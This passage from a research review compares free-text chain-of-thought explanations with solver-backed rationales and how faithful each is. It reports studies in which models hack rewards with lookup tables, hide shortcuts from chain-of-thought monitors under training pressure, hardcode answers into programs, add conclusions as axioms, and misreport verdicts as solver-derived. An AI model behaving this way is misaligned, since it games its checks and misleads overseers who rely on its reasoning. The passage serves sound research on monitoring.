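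In the first experiment, a small Gemma 3 model learned arithmetic from problems that included a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to follow the guess but seldom mentioned it. All four methods made the guess appear in the chain much more often, and CoT Gradient also clearly improved accuracy when the guess was wrong. But a chain counted as mentioning the guess if it simply contained the guessed number. When the guess is right, a chain that works through the arithmetic will contain that number too.

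A second test from the same experiment is more convincing because it is an intervention. The researchers changed the guessed number in either the question or the chain and compared how much each change shifted the answer probabilities. Ordinary training made the models increasingly sensitive to the question. With three of the four methods, the models were about equally sensitive to both or more sensitive to the chain. This is direct evidence that the training changed what the answer depends on.

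In the second experiment, models repaired faulty code and earned a reward for passing a set of visible tests. Whichever method the researchers used, all the models learned to cheat by writing a lookup table. If the tests check that a function turns 2 into 4 and 3 into 6, for example, a model can store those two results without fixing the function. Nearly all the solutions passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed the hidden ones. The chain almost never revealed the lookup table after ordinary training or Gradient mask, but it did so much more often with the other three methods.

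The last experiment tested whether the effect carried over to a shortcut absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without any hints, then added wrong hints when testing it. CoT Gradient did not reduce accuracy on questions without hints, and the model followed wrong hints about as often as after ordinary training. When it followed one, its chain of thought was more likely to show that it had. This training seems to make shortcuts easier to see, though not reliably rarer, which helps someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

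### Training on what the model writes

Rewarding or penalizing the reasoning text itself can make it less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with *reward hacking* (earning reward through shortcuts instead of doing the task) became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

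If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. The 61% drop would then mostly reflect less explicit wording. Someone reading the reasoning would still have seen nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end of the run, but would have misjudged the trend, because the model mentioned shortcuts less while taking more of them.

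This was a small run and not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was not visible. The mentions stayed roughly constant in that run, so the pressure on the written reasoning is the likely cause. The effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Cheng (2026), who quotes these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their chains of thought, and a model with less control might hide less.

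Jia and colleagues avoid this pressure because their reward depends on the answer and not on the chain's content, but Feng and colleagues face it when they use VeriCoT for training. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chains that passed the checker, then used preference optimization to favor passing chains over failing ones. The second stage raised the pass rate from 22.9% to 26.8% on BioASQ and from 23.2% to 27.8% on ProofWriter, but changed accuracy by less than a point on either. The model may have started to reason more carefully, or it may have learned to write more valid arguments for answers it would have given anyway. Pass rates and accuracy can't distinguish the two. In Somov and colleagues' work on fact-checking, preference optimization had already made a model more consistent with its checklists without making it more responsive to changes in them.

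## How much of the process a solver's guarantee covers

A model can write a program for an answer it has already worked out, just as it can write valid steps for an answer it would have given anyway. The solver will still run the program and return its output, so the guarantee A = S(C) still holds. The first dispute between the two approaches is about how much that guarantee is worth when nobody knows how the model arrived at the program.

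### Formalizing, solving and reporting

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide a solver-backed system into three stages. A language model turns the question into a formula or program, a solver runs it, and the language model turns the result into the sentence that the user reads. With V for the solver's output, the sequence is

Q → C → V → A

In a scheduling problem, for example, Q lists when three people are busy, C is those times written as constraints, V is "Monday, 09:00, 09:30", and A is a message telling the user to meet at nine. The guarantee covers only the step from C to V, V = S(C). Some solvers also return a certificate, such as a set of values that satisfies every constraint, which anyone can check without trusting the solver. But it shows only that the result is correct for C.

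A language model that writes the final message can misstate a correct verdict, although this was rare in Huang and Deng's tests when nothing in the text interfered. A system can avoid the risk by printing the solver's output directly or by translating it with a fixed rule, which *Logic-LM* offers as an option, so that A = S(C) still holds.

The formalizing step is harder to guarantee. On their project page for Faithful CoT, Lyu and colleagues list the interpretability of the translation stage as an open challenge. *Logic-LM* describes the model's job as "representing the problem in symbolic language" instead of solving it step by step. The prompt asks for this, but the model may still solve the problem while deciding what to write.

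The solver's output also reveals little about the quality of the translation. Huang and Deng count a formula as faithful if it gives the same verdict as the formula the user intended. A yes/no question has only two possible verdicts, so a formula that misrepresents the question can easily pass this test by chance.

### A program that only prints the answer

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, give a real example from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to write a program that would plan a meeting with someone called Robert in another part of the city. Before writing any code, it worked out the plan in its chain of thought, or *trace*. Leaving at 10:58 and travelling for 17 minutes would get the user there at 11:15, in time for a two-hour meeting. It then wrote a program that, with the wording shortened,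 looks like this:

```
itinerary = [
 "9:00 Start (Nob Hill)",
 "Wait there till 10:58",
 "11:15 Reach Presidio after a 17-minute trip",
 "11:15 to 1:15 Meeting with Robert"
]
print(itinerary)
```

The program satisfies A = S(C) and meets the three requirements that Jia and colleagues set for a faithful rationale. Anyone who has read it knows the output, the question adds no further information, and changing 1:15 to 2:15 in the code changes the answer. But the program doesn't explain the answer, because it leaves out the hours when Robert is available and the minimum length of the meeting. A reader can't tell why the user should leave at 10:58 or whether an earlier meeting was possible.

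The reasons are in the trace, which is ordinary free text that the solver's guarantee doesn't cover. A solver prevents a model from answering without using its rationale, but it can't stop the model from finding the answer first and writing it into the rationale.

### How often the model solves the problem first

To find out how common this is, Amonkar and colleagues examined 2,000 traces and the programs that followed them. They used three reasoning models (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and 100 problems from each of four datasets. Two datasets involve scheduling meetings, one consists of logic grid puzzles, and one involves rearranging blocks. The models wrote some programs in Python, where they had to design the search for a solution, and others in a *declarative* language, where the program states what counts as a solution and leaves the search to a solver.

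The researchers define *solver-like behavior* as text in the trace that assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns. Their toy example is a seating problem with three chairs, in which Ann sits to the left of Bob and Cy is not in chair 1. A model is formalizing when it plans to give each person a variable from 1 to 3, but it has started solving the problem when it reasons that only Ann can be in chair 1.

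Solver-like behavior appeared in 85% of the traces and took up 24% of their length. In 77% of all traces, the solver-like passages contained a complete answer. The prompts for Python and Z3 (the declarative language on three of the datasets) had told the models to let the program solve the problem instead of solving it in prose.

Of the 1,791 programs that ran and produced output, 163 (9%) took at least part of the answer from the trace instead of computing it. The last column below covers only cases in which the trace's answer was wrong and the researchers could check it.

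| Type of program | What it does | Number | Correct despite a wrong answer in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | Prints the answer from the trace | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | Computes an answer, but with some decisions from the trace written in | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | Searches in an order, or with a tie-break, that leads to the trace's answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | Searches under all the constraints | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

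The solver's guarantee fails most clearly for the hardcoded programs, because they repeat any mistake the model made in its trace. All 26 hardcoded programs with a correct answer in the trace passed the usual test, so checking outputs doesn't reveal hardcoding when the trace is right. Of the 45 hardcoded programs that the researchers could check, 19 (about two in five) gave a wrong answer.

GPT-OSS wrote all 47 of the programs that hardcoded a full answer, every one in Python, and 40 of them were for the same dataset of meeting plans. The other two models wrote none, so the overall figure is a poor guide to what a typical model does. But of the 100 Python programs GPT-OSS wrote for meeting planning, 40 were useless as explanations.

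When the trace's answer was wrong, 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer, so they are less independent than their label suggests. Amonkar and colleagues note that their classification may have missed subtler borrowing from the trace. A simpler possibility is that the model misread the question once and carried the misreading into both the trace and the program. Either way, agreement between the two is weak evidence that the answer is right.

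One of their examples shows how the answer can influence a program that does its own search. GPT-OSS had to schedule a half-hour meeting for three people, one of whom, Frank, did not want to meet after 9:30. The model was unsure whether this meant the meeting had to start or end by 9:30. It worked out that the only free slot was 9:00 to 9:30, then decided to require an end by 9:30 "to be safe". The program finds the slot by searching every possible start time. The choice of interpretation made no difference here because another participant was busy from 9:30, but the program doesn't show that the model chose how to interpret the constraint after finding an answer.

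On the meeting plans, solver-like text took up about 20 percentage points more of the trace in Python than in Z3, probably because a model that has to design a search is likely to try it out. This difference suggests that systems such as LINC and SatLM, where the model only states the problem, are less prone to hardcoding than systems where it writes the whole procedure.

These figures depend on another language model, Gemma 4 31B, which labelled the traces and programs. It agreed with a human annotator on 103 of 110 paragraphs, but the researchers checked its classification of programs on only 60 examples. They also had to leave out the leading closed models, which people use most, because the developers provide at most a summary of the trace, so nobody outside those companies can run the test on them.

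### Hiding the values until the program runs

Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves had a limited effect. Amonkar and colleagues tried two warnings, each with a worked example, and the solver-like share of the trace fell by only about a quarter. The number of GPT-OSS programs that hardcoded a meeting plan fell from 40 to 0 with the first warning and to 1 with the second. But with the first warning, the number of programs with some decisions written in rose from 11 to 15. Some of these now encoded the problem but still visited people in an order the model had chosen in its trace.

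Withholding the information that the model would need to solve the problem worked much better. The researchers replaced every name, time and duration with a placeholder. In condensed form, part of one scheduling problem looked like this:

```
Find a slot of length D1 on Day1 for Person1 and Person2.
Work hours: T3 to T5.
Person2 is busy from T3 to T2 and from T4 to T6.
```

The placeholders' numbering carried no information about which times came first. The model had to write a program using placeholders such as T3 and D1, and the program received the real values, such as 9:00 and 30 minutes, only when it ran. The model could still write out everyone's commitments and the rules for a valid meeting, but it couldn't know which slot was free.

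Solver-like text fell from an average of 2,820 tokens per problem to 78, and the share of traces containing any fell from 94% to 15%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The biggest improvement was for GPT-OSS on meeting plans in Python, from 66% to 82%. For 13 of the 28 problems that this model newly got right, its earlier program had borrowed from the trace. However, Qwen's reasoning became 54% longer on average, partly because it had to allow for values it didn't have access to.

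If the model writes the program before it knows the values, it can't have chosen the answer first, so the program has to compute it. This is the best way to prevent programs that only print an answer the model has already chosen. The solver's guarantee then covers how the answer was produced, as most people probably assume it does.

The remedy applies only when the values in a question can be separated from its structure. Amonkar and colleagues tested it with two models on the two scheduling datasets, where replacing "9:00" with "T3" leaves the task intact. In many other questions, the values are harder to separate. Lyu's question about whether a pear sinks in water depends on two densities, which the model supplies from memory. If the words "pear" and "water" were hidden, the model couldn't recall either density. Someone could instead withhold the densities and have a database supply them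 at run time, but they would first need to know that the answer depends on density, and recognizing that is most of what the model contributes.

### Mistranslated premises and added axioms

A program can compute its answer correctly but misstate the problem it was meant to solve. An earlier paper from the same group, *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025), looked at why programs for scheduling problems and logic puzzles went wrong. The most common reason was that the model had copied a constraint incorrectly, for example by treating a start time as an end time. Such mistakes accounted for 95% of the errors in meaning in the sample from one model, Qwen3-32B. The solver can't detect them because the altered constraint is as valid as the original.

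These mistranslations look accidental. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* whether models also mistranslate in ways that help them reach an answer. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and had them write the premises as axioms, the conclusion as a theorem, and a proof, all in the language Lean. Lean checks whether the proof follows from the axioms, but not whether the axioms match the English. They count a mistranslation as *formalization gaming* if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not, whether or not the model intended this.

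The researchers found little evidence that models changed the translation to fit a verdict when they wrote everything in a single pass. When the models chose their own verdict, they were right 94% to 98% of the time that they claimed to have proved or disproved a conclusion, and otherwise they mostly reported that they could do neither. In another version, the researchers told the models which verdict to prove and ran each problem both ways. If a model proves a statement in one run and its negation in the other, it has probably changed the translation, since consistent premises can't support both. After the researchers removed problems with faulty premises, this happened on at most 4 of the 203 problems from FOLIO. It was more common on the other dataset, where some of the questions were ambiguous.

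With a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, 35% of the wrong proofs had an unfaithful translation, compared with 16% without the hint. These figures come from only 17 and 12 cases.

The results changed when the researchers separated the stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then received them back with the original question and had to add a proof without modifying them. Over three runs of every problem, GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion the model was supposed to prove. GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mostly as a last resort. On problems where it did so in only some runs, those runs had taken more attempts than the others.

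DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms at the second stage. Its errors came earlier and were harder to find. In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs another rule that connects Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It had written in its trace that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof succeeded, and the answer, "true", matched the answer key.

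Lean only checks the proof that the language model writes, so the model can add an axiom when it fails to find a proof. In a system such as LINC, a theorem prover searches for the proof, so the language model cannot add an axiom when the search fails. Even with Lean, a simple program can compare the axioms before and after the proof and reject any changes, which is how Kim and colleagues found the 107 cases. DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation is more serious for solvers because it happens before any solver runs. A theorem prover given the same axioms would also have returned "true".

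Kim and colleagues may have found a low rate of gaming in a single pass partly because they couldn't detect all of it. They relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 to judge whether translations were faithful, and it missed both the Olympic example and a case in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. When they checked 50 of its judgments by hand, they found six errors it had missed.

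More recent models seem to make fewer such mistakes, at least in mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it as well formed and two language models judged that it had the right meaning. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could revise its work after error messages, produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of the statements but faithful translations for only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real translation errors. Lean's error messages helped the agent write more statements that Lean accepted, but nearly half of these additional statements were judged to have the wrong meaning.

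One of the two judges accepted 83% of the statements from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% from GPT-5.2 when it had a single attempt and no tools. In a follow-up review of the 54 well-formed translations that failed the test, only 4 contained translation errors, and mistakes by the judges explained most of the other failures. This result favours the defenders of solvers, because it suggests that better models largely avoid mistranslation. However, textbook mathematics is unusually precise. A sentence about winning medals in Tokyo leaves more for the model to fill in, and there may be no single correct way to do it.

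### Faithful to which process?

A correct formal proof may have little to do with the written argument it was meant to translate. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write the same argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but the argument they asked the model to translate is still wrong.

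Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. At one point, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the closest Lean result needs five because it calculates the bound differently. They argue that the Lean code establishes the theorem but doesn't verify every argument in the paper. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

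Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the process behind the model's output. For solver-backed rationales, "the model" could mean the whole system, including the solver, or the language model alone. If it means the whole system, the output is the answer, and the program accurately represents the last part of the process. If it means the language model alone, the output is the program, which can't explain why the model wrote it. People who call these systems faithful usually mean the whole system, while their critics are asking about the language model.

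Which process matters depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose a model writes a program to decide whether Charlie, from the earlier example, qualifies for a benefit. The program requires him to be under 21 and live with a parent, and the solver finds that he qualifies. An official can confirm that the decision follows from that rule and that the rule matches the regulations. But Charlie's program wouldn't show whether the model would have written "under 18" for an applicant with a different name. To find out, the official would have to change the name, run the whole system again and compare the two programs, which is the kind of counterfactual test researchers use on free-text explanations. In this case, replacing the name with a placeholder would also help, since a model that never sees the name can't be influenced by it.

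### Inspecting and rerunning the program

Defenders of solvers can reply that the failures are uncommon and that a formal rationale makes them easier to find. In Amonkar and colleagues' study, 91% of the programs that ran computed the answer from scratch, even though most of the models had already worked it out. For those programs, the solver-like text was redundant and did not secretly supply the answer. An ordinary chain of thought gives no comparable assurance about any individual answer.

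The worst programs, which hardcode their answers, are also the easiest to recognize. The program for the meeting with Robert is visibly just four lines of text and an instruction to print them. Readers can also test a program by changing the facts. If Robert becomes available an hour later, a program that encodes his availability will produce a new plan once that line is edited, but the hardcoded program has no such line. This test requires neither access to the model's weights nor a second model to judge the result. The schoolbook explanation that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave for its addition had no such visible flaw.

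This reply is strong for hardcoded answers but weaker for mistranslation. A person comparing the code with the question could notice that the code wrongly uses "adores" for a design by Max, but only if they read every premise closely and knew what the question meant. The Olympic example is harder, because many people would accept "the United States won the most medals in the last Olympics" as a fair reading of the premise. Rerunning the program wouldn't help, because the solver would return the same answer from the same mistranslated premise.

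## Which questions each approach can handle

The second dispute is over how many questions can't be turned into a program for a solver to run. Free-text explanations can accompany any answer, but researchers have tested their faithfulness on a much narrower range of questions than people ask, so this approach may be less general than it looks.

### Questions that depend on recalled facts

In the early work, solvers lost most clearly on StrategyQA, a dataset of yes/no questions that leave the model to supply the facts. A typical question, which is also the title of the paper that introduced the dataset, is "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" To answer it with a program, a model has to work out that it should compare two dates, recall roughly when Aristotle died and when laptops appeared, and write both dates down. The solver then only has to compare two numbers. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic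 AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes the dataset as a test of whether a model has the facts it needs and can select the relevant ones.

With Codex, Lyu and colleagues got 63.0% of these questions right using Faithful CoT and 72.5% using an ordinary chain of thought. Codex scored 63.9% when it answered with no reasoning, so writing a program did not improve accuracy. The gap grew when they sampled several outputs and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy to 79.8% with the chain of thought but only to 65.2% with Faithful CoT.

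Lyu and colleagues looked at questions that the chain of thought got right and Faithful CoT got wrong. Syntax errors accounted for 29% of these failures. In another 17% the model failed to break the question into relevant subquestions, in 10% it recalled a fact wrongly, and in 10% it reasoned badly from the facts to the answer. They attribute much of this to Datalog, which was rare in Codex's training data and seemed to disrupt the ordinary-language part of the rationale as well. That part of the loss should shrink as models learn Datalog better. Lyu and colleagues also point out that many StrategyQA questions are hard because of the facts, not the reasoning. A better command of Datalog won't change that, and a solver adds little when the reasoning is as simple as comparing two dates, which the language model can already do.

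Lyu and colleagues also had crowd workers read the rationales behind correct answers. The workers judged more than 90% of them fully correct for arithmetic, robot planning and questions about sports, but only 66.7% for StrategyQA. The researchers checked the complaints about StrategyQA and found only 8.3% of them mistaken. So for about 30% of the correct StrategyQA answers, the rationale was flawed, even though the solver guaranteed that the answer followed from it. A flawed rationale can easily lead to the right answer on a yes/no question, as in the earlier example about Karachi.

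### Contracts and their unstated assumptions

A contract's unstated assumptions are harder to identify than a fact such as the date of Aristotle's death. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) uses examples from ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage from a contract with a statement. The passage may guarantee the statement (*entailment*), rule it out (*contradiction*), or do neither (*neutral*).

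The original labels reflect how people would ordinarily interpret the contracts. The researchers replaced them with labels based on a stricter rule that a solver can apply. With P for the passage and H for the statement, the rule is

entailment: "P and not H" is impossible

contradiction: "P and H" is impossible

neutral: everything else

The paper's table covers 500 examples, although its text gives the number as 400. In the table, 109 labels changed, 89 of them to neutral. About a third of the statements originally labeled "entailment" needed an assumption that wasn't in the passage. Even with the strict rule, two annotators agreed on only 81% of examples, and they disagreed mostly about whether a statement was entailed or neutral.

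One clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The statement is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. In simplified form, the reasoning looks like this:

```
Clause:     every permitted use serves the purpose of the disclosure
Statement:  every permitted use serves a purpose stated in the agreement
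Missing:    the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure
```

To test for entailment, a solver looks for a situation in which the clause is true and the statement is false. Suppose the agreement mentions only a possible merger, and one company later sends the other some designs to get a quote for a repair. Using the designs for the quote complies with the clause but goes beyond the purposes stated in the agreement, so the solver returns "neutral". If someone adds the missing line, no such situation exists and the solver returns "entailment".

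A model that answers "entailment" has supplied a premise that isn't in the text, and in a dispute over those designs, the two companies would be arguing about that premise. The solver has the advantage of exposing this assumption. A lawyer could still reasonably object that "neutral" is too strict, because non-disclosure agreements usually say what the information is for, and someone who refuses to assume it may be misreading the document. Wang and colleagues suggest extending the solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would change "neutral" to another verdict, and leaving a lawyer to decide whether to accept them.

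They tested five models on 610 examples, including some new ones written to supply a missing assumption. In the simplest set-up, the model chose a label directly. In two others, it first translated the passage and the statement into logic. It then either judged the formulas itself, as if it were running the solver, or passed them to the real solver, Z3. The table gives the accuracy of each set-up.

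| Model | Label only | Formulas judged by the model | Formulas run by Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always choosing the most common label would have scored 48%. With Z3, three of the five models scored about that or lower.

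The results support the complaint that models add their own premises. In the simplest set-up, the prompt told models to rely only on the passage and not to assume common business practice. They still wrongly labelled neutral examples as "entailment", and these errors affected 12% to 30% of all examples. With Z3, the range fell to 1% to 13%.

But Z3 also missed entailments by the strict standard. For every model except Claude, between 15% and 27% of all examples were entailments that Z3 labeled neutral. The strict labels already exclude statements that need an outside assumption, so in most of these cases the passage probably contained the necessary link and the translation lost it. A "neutral" verdict can therefore mean either that the contract leaves something open or that the model translated it badly, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. Even after three repair attempts, 24% of DeepSeek's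 programs and 29% of Llama's failed to run, while all of Claude's ran.

Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy, based on the set-up in which the model judged its own formulas. But only Claude improved by much, and two models did worse. This set-up also loses the solver's guarantee that the verdict follows from the formulas. The models often reported "entailment" or "contradiction" as if a solver had derived it, when Z3 returned "neutral" for the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*. Its frequency ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate drops to 28.6% when invalid programs are excluded. A user who sees the formulas and the verdict would naturally assume that the verdict follows from the formulas, but has no more assurance of this than with a chain of thought.

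Claude's reported accuracy with Z3 may be too low. It implies that 25.5% of examples were labeled wrong, but the paper's breakdown of Claude's wrong labels adds up to only 12%. If the breakdown is right, Claude did better with Z3 than by judging the formulas itself.

Solvers can fail in the same way on much simpler material. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) tested LINC on FOLIO with five open models. With each model, LINC scored 3 to 20 points below chain of thought. In a typical failure, the model writes "Dog" in one formula and "CuteDog" in another. Without a rule that every cute dog is a dog, the theorem prover returns "uncertain".

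This strictness helps when common sense is misleading, because a model that fills gaps with what is usually true will do well on ordinary questions but badly on odd ones. Bansal and colleagues also used 81 problems in which an earlier team had replaced the nouns with implausible ones without changing the logic. The replacements lowered the models' accuracy by 11 to 41 points when they answered directly, but changed LINC's accuracy by less than 5 points. With chain of thought, accuracy held steady for three of the models and fell by 20 points or more for the other two.

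### Programs that run but mean the wrong thing

A program that runs but misstates the question is harder to catch than one that doesn't run. Better models have reduced failures to run more than they have reduced misstatements. In 2024, *FLARE* reported that language models wrote Prolog that ran in 67% of cases. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, had GPT-4o write programs for AR-LSAT, a set of 230 logic puzzles from the Law School Admission Test. When a program failed to run, they gave the model the error message and let it try again.

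| Rounds of repair allowed | Programs that ran | Correct answers among those that ran |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 41.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 37.3% |

With two rounds of repair, nearly every program ran, but fewer than half of those gave the right answer. The drop after a third round is probably chance, because that round affected only the few programs that still didn't run. The table mainly shows that error messages help a model write valid code but do little to help it represent the puzzle correctly.

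To catch programs with the wrong meaning, Ni and colleagues relied on the fact that each puzzle has exactly one right option. Suppose a question asks which of five people must speak on Tuesday. If the model leaves out a clue, the solver may no longer be able to single out one person. If it reverses a clue, the program may contradict itself and leave no valid answer. With S(C) now standing for the set of options that the solver accepts, their method keeps a program C only if

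|S(C)| = 1

The model drafts 20 plans in ordinary language and writes a program from each. The method discards the programs that fail the check and takes the most common answer from the rest. With GPT-4, discarding the failed programs raised accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%. Without the check, increasing the number of programs from 10 to 20 added less than a percentage point, so repetition alone does not explain the gain.

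A mistranslation can still pass the check if it leaves only one option and that option is wrong. Among questions with at least one surviving program, about 15% of the final answers were wrong. The check also requires knowing beforehand that one option must be right, which is normal in an exam but not in a contract. When a contract clause leaves a matter open, a program that reports this is correct, even though it doesn't single out one answer.

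### The growing range of formal methods

Defenders of solvers can reply that the early results came from weak models. On AR-LSAT, Ni and colleagues' method raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 83.0% to 93.8%. With Kimi-K2.5, the method scored 95.4% and chain of thought scored 95.7%, so the user gets a program for each answer with almost no loss of accuracy.

*Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) reports similar results. The study compared the two approaches on three standard logic benchmarks using four models, including GPT-5, and the average difference was less than one point for each. On artificial problems that needed 14 to 17 steps, the solver approach was 14 points more accurate. The solver approach also became less accurate as problems got longer, because the models made more translation errors, but chain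 of thought lost more accuracy. The problems were clearly worded and used plain first-order logic, so the results don't show how well solvers would handle a real contract.

The most impressive example of the growing range of questions solvers can handle comes from mathematics. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which Bastounis and colleagues examined, includes a version that Lean has checked, and it is far more complex than the school arithmetic in the first solver papers. Lean certifies the theorem, but the proof doesn't record how the model found it, including which approaches it tried and abandoned and what led it to this one.

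Progress in mathematics may also be a poor guide to progress on less precise material. In the confidentiality example, better translation can't supply the missing assumption, because the clause doesn't contain it.

For other questions, a program is easy to write but not worth following. A model could predict resignations with a program that answers "yes" for anyone with less than a year of service and a salary below some threshold. The solver would run it and the answer would follow from the rule, but the rule would be crude and the threshold arbitrary. The main limit on solvers is that, for many questions, nobody has a rule good enough to decide the answer.

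### The narrow range of free-text tests

The prediction test can handle the resignation question, which is an advantage over a solver. But most of the work on the test has used questions with two possible answers, either about people described in tables, as in Mayne and colleagues' study, or from StrategyQA.

The main reason to prefer free-text explanations is that they suit any kind of question, but their best results are on questions that resemble a form with boxes to fill in. The evidence that they help gets weaker as the questions become more like ordinary conversation, and they didn't help at all on Karvonen and colleagues' cases from real chatbot conversations.

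Unlearning has been tested even more narrowly, only on multiple-choice questions that the models, most of them small, answered the same way with and without a chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* used an older test, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, on a much larger model. It also used only multiple-choice tasks, which the researchers chose because they expected written reasoning to help.

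A practical reason for these choices is that both kinds of test depend on seeing whether an answer has changed, which is simple when the options are A to D. Two drafts of a letter will differ in many ways even if the model had the same reasons for both. Limpijankit and colleagues' method of dividing explanations into separate points is one way to address this problem, though it worked much less reliably on medical advice than on news.

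Researchers have tried all of these approaches on StrategyQA, which allows a rough comparison, although the studies used different models and measured different things. Lyu and colleagues' solver did no better than direct answers. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations helped language models predict GPT-4's answers but hardly helped people. In Mitsuhashi and colleagues' experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning an irrelevant sentence changed about three-quarters as many answers as unlearning a real step. Free text should have the advantage on general-knowledge questions like these, but the evidence for its faithfulness on them is mixed.

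Solver-backed rationales still cover fewer questions than free-text explanations, because a solver can only help with questions that a model can formalize. A free-text explanation of an open-ended answer may be faithful even though nobody has found a good way to test it, and people can read and question it in the meantime.

### Requirements and costs

Solvers usually run quickly. On AR-LSAT with GPT-4o, only one program in 4,600 exceeded the 30-second limit. Most of the computation comes from the language model, which used about 2,000 tokens for a chain of thought and 6,300 for a plan and a program. Even so, writing programs can achieve higher accuracy with fewer total tokens. Five programs took about 31,000 tokens and reached 64.0% accuracy, while a vote among 20 chains of thought took about 40,000 and reached 38.4%.

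The two approaches also require work at different times. A system with a solver must produce a program for every question, but it provides a guarantee about each answer. Researchers can test free-text explanations once, on a sample of questions, and each new explanation then requires only generating its text. The test measures average faithfulness, so it can't guarantee that any one explanation is faithful.

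| | Solver | Prediction test | Unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A question that the model can formalize, with all the necessary assumptions written down | Related questions with answers that an observer can predict; no access to the weights | Access to the weights, fixed answer options, and the same answer with and without a chain of thought |
| Main range of tests | Arithmetic, logic puzzles, planning, some general knowledge and contracts | Questions with two answers, mostly about people in tables or general knowledge; a few studies of open-ended answers | Multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, mostly with small models |
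| Cost | About 6,300 tokens for one program or 125,000 for 20 (GPT-4o on AR-LSAT), for every question | Ten predictions for each pair of questions with five predictors, for a sample | One altered model for each sentence, or about 4 to 5 minutes per question with small models, for a sample |

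## Whether the measures show what caused the answer

When a solver runs a program to get an answer, we already know that the program produced it. Finding out whether a free-text explanation produced the answer takes an experiment, and the remaining dispute is over whether the prediction and unlearning tests are the right experiments. An explanation that had nothing to do with the answer can score well on either test, and one that reports a real cause can score badly.

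It is difficult to measure whether a model's reasons caused its answer, partly because the claim can mean two things. Writing the text may have led the model to its answer, as when it works through a long sum step by step. Or the text may correctly describe something that led to the answer. An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have caused the answer, but it may still describe the cause accurately.

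### What each test changes

In the prediction test, researchers alter the question and record the new answer. This intervention on the question shows which details the answer depends on. But they never alter the explanation to see whether the answer changes. They only check whether the answers fit what the explanation implies, and that fit is an association. Showing the explanation to a predictor or withholding it intervenes on the predictor, not on the model that answered.

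Unlearning is an intervention on the model itself. With M for the model and W for its weights, the researchers compare two direct answers:

before: A = M(Q; W)

after: A* = M(Q; W*)

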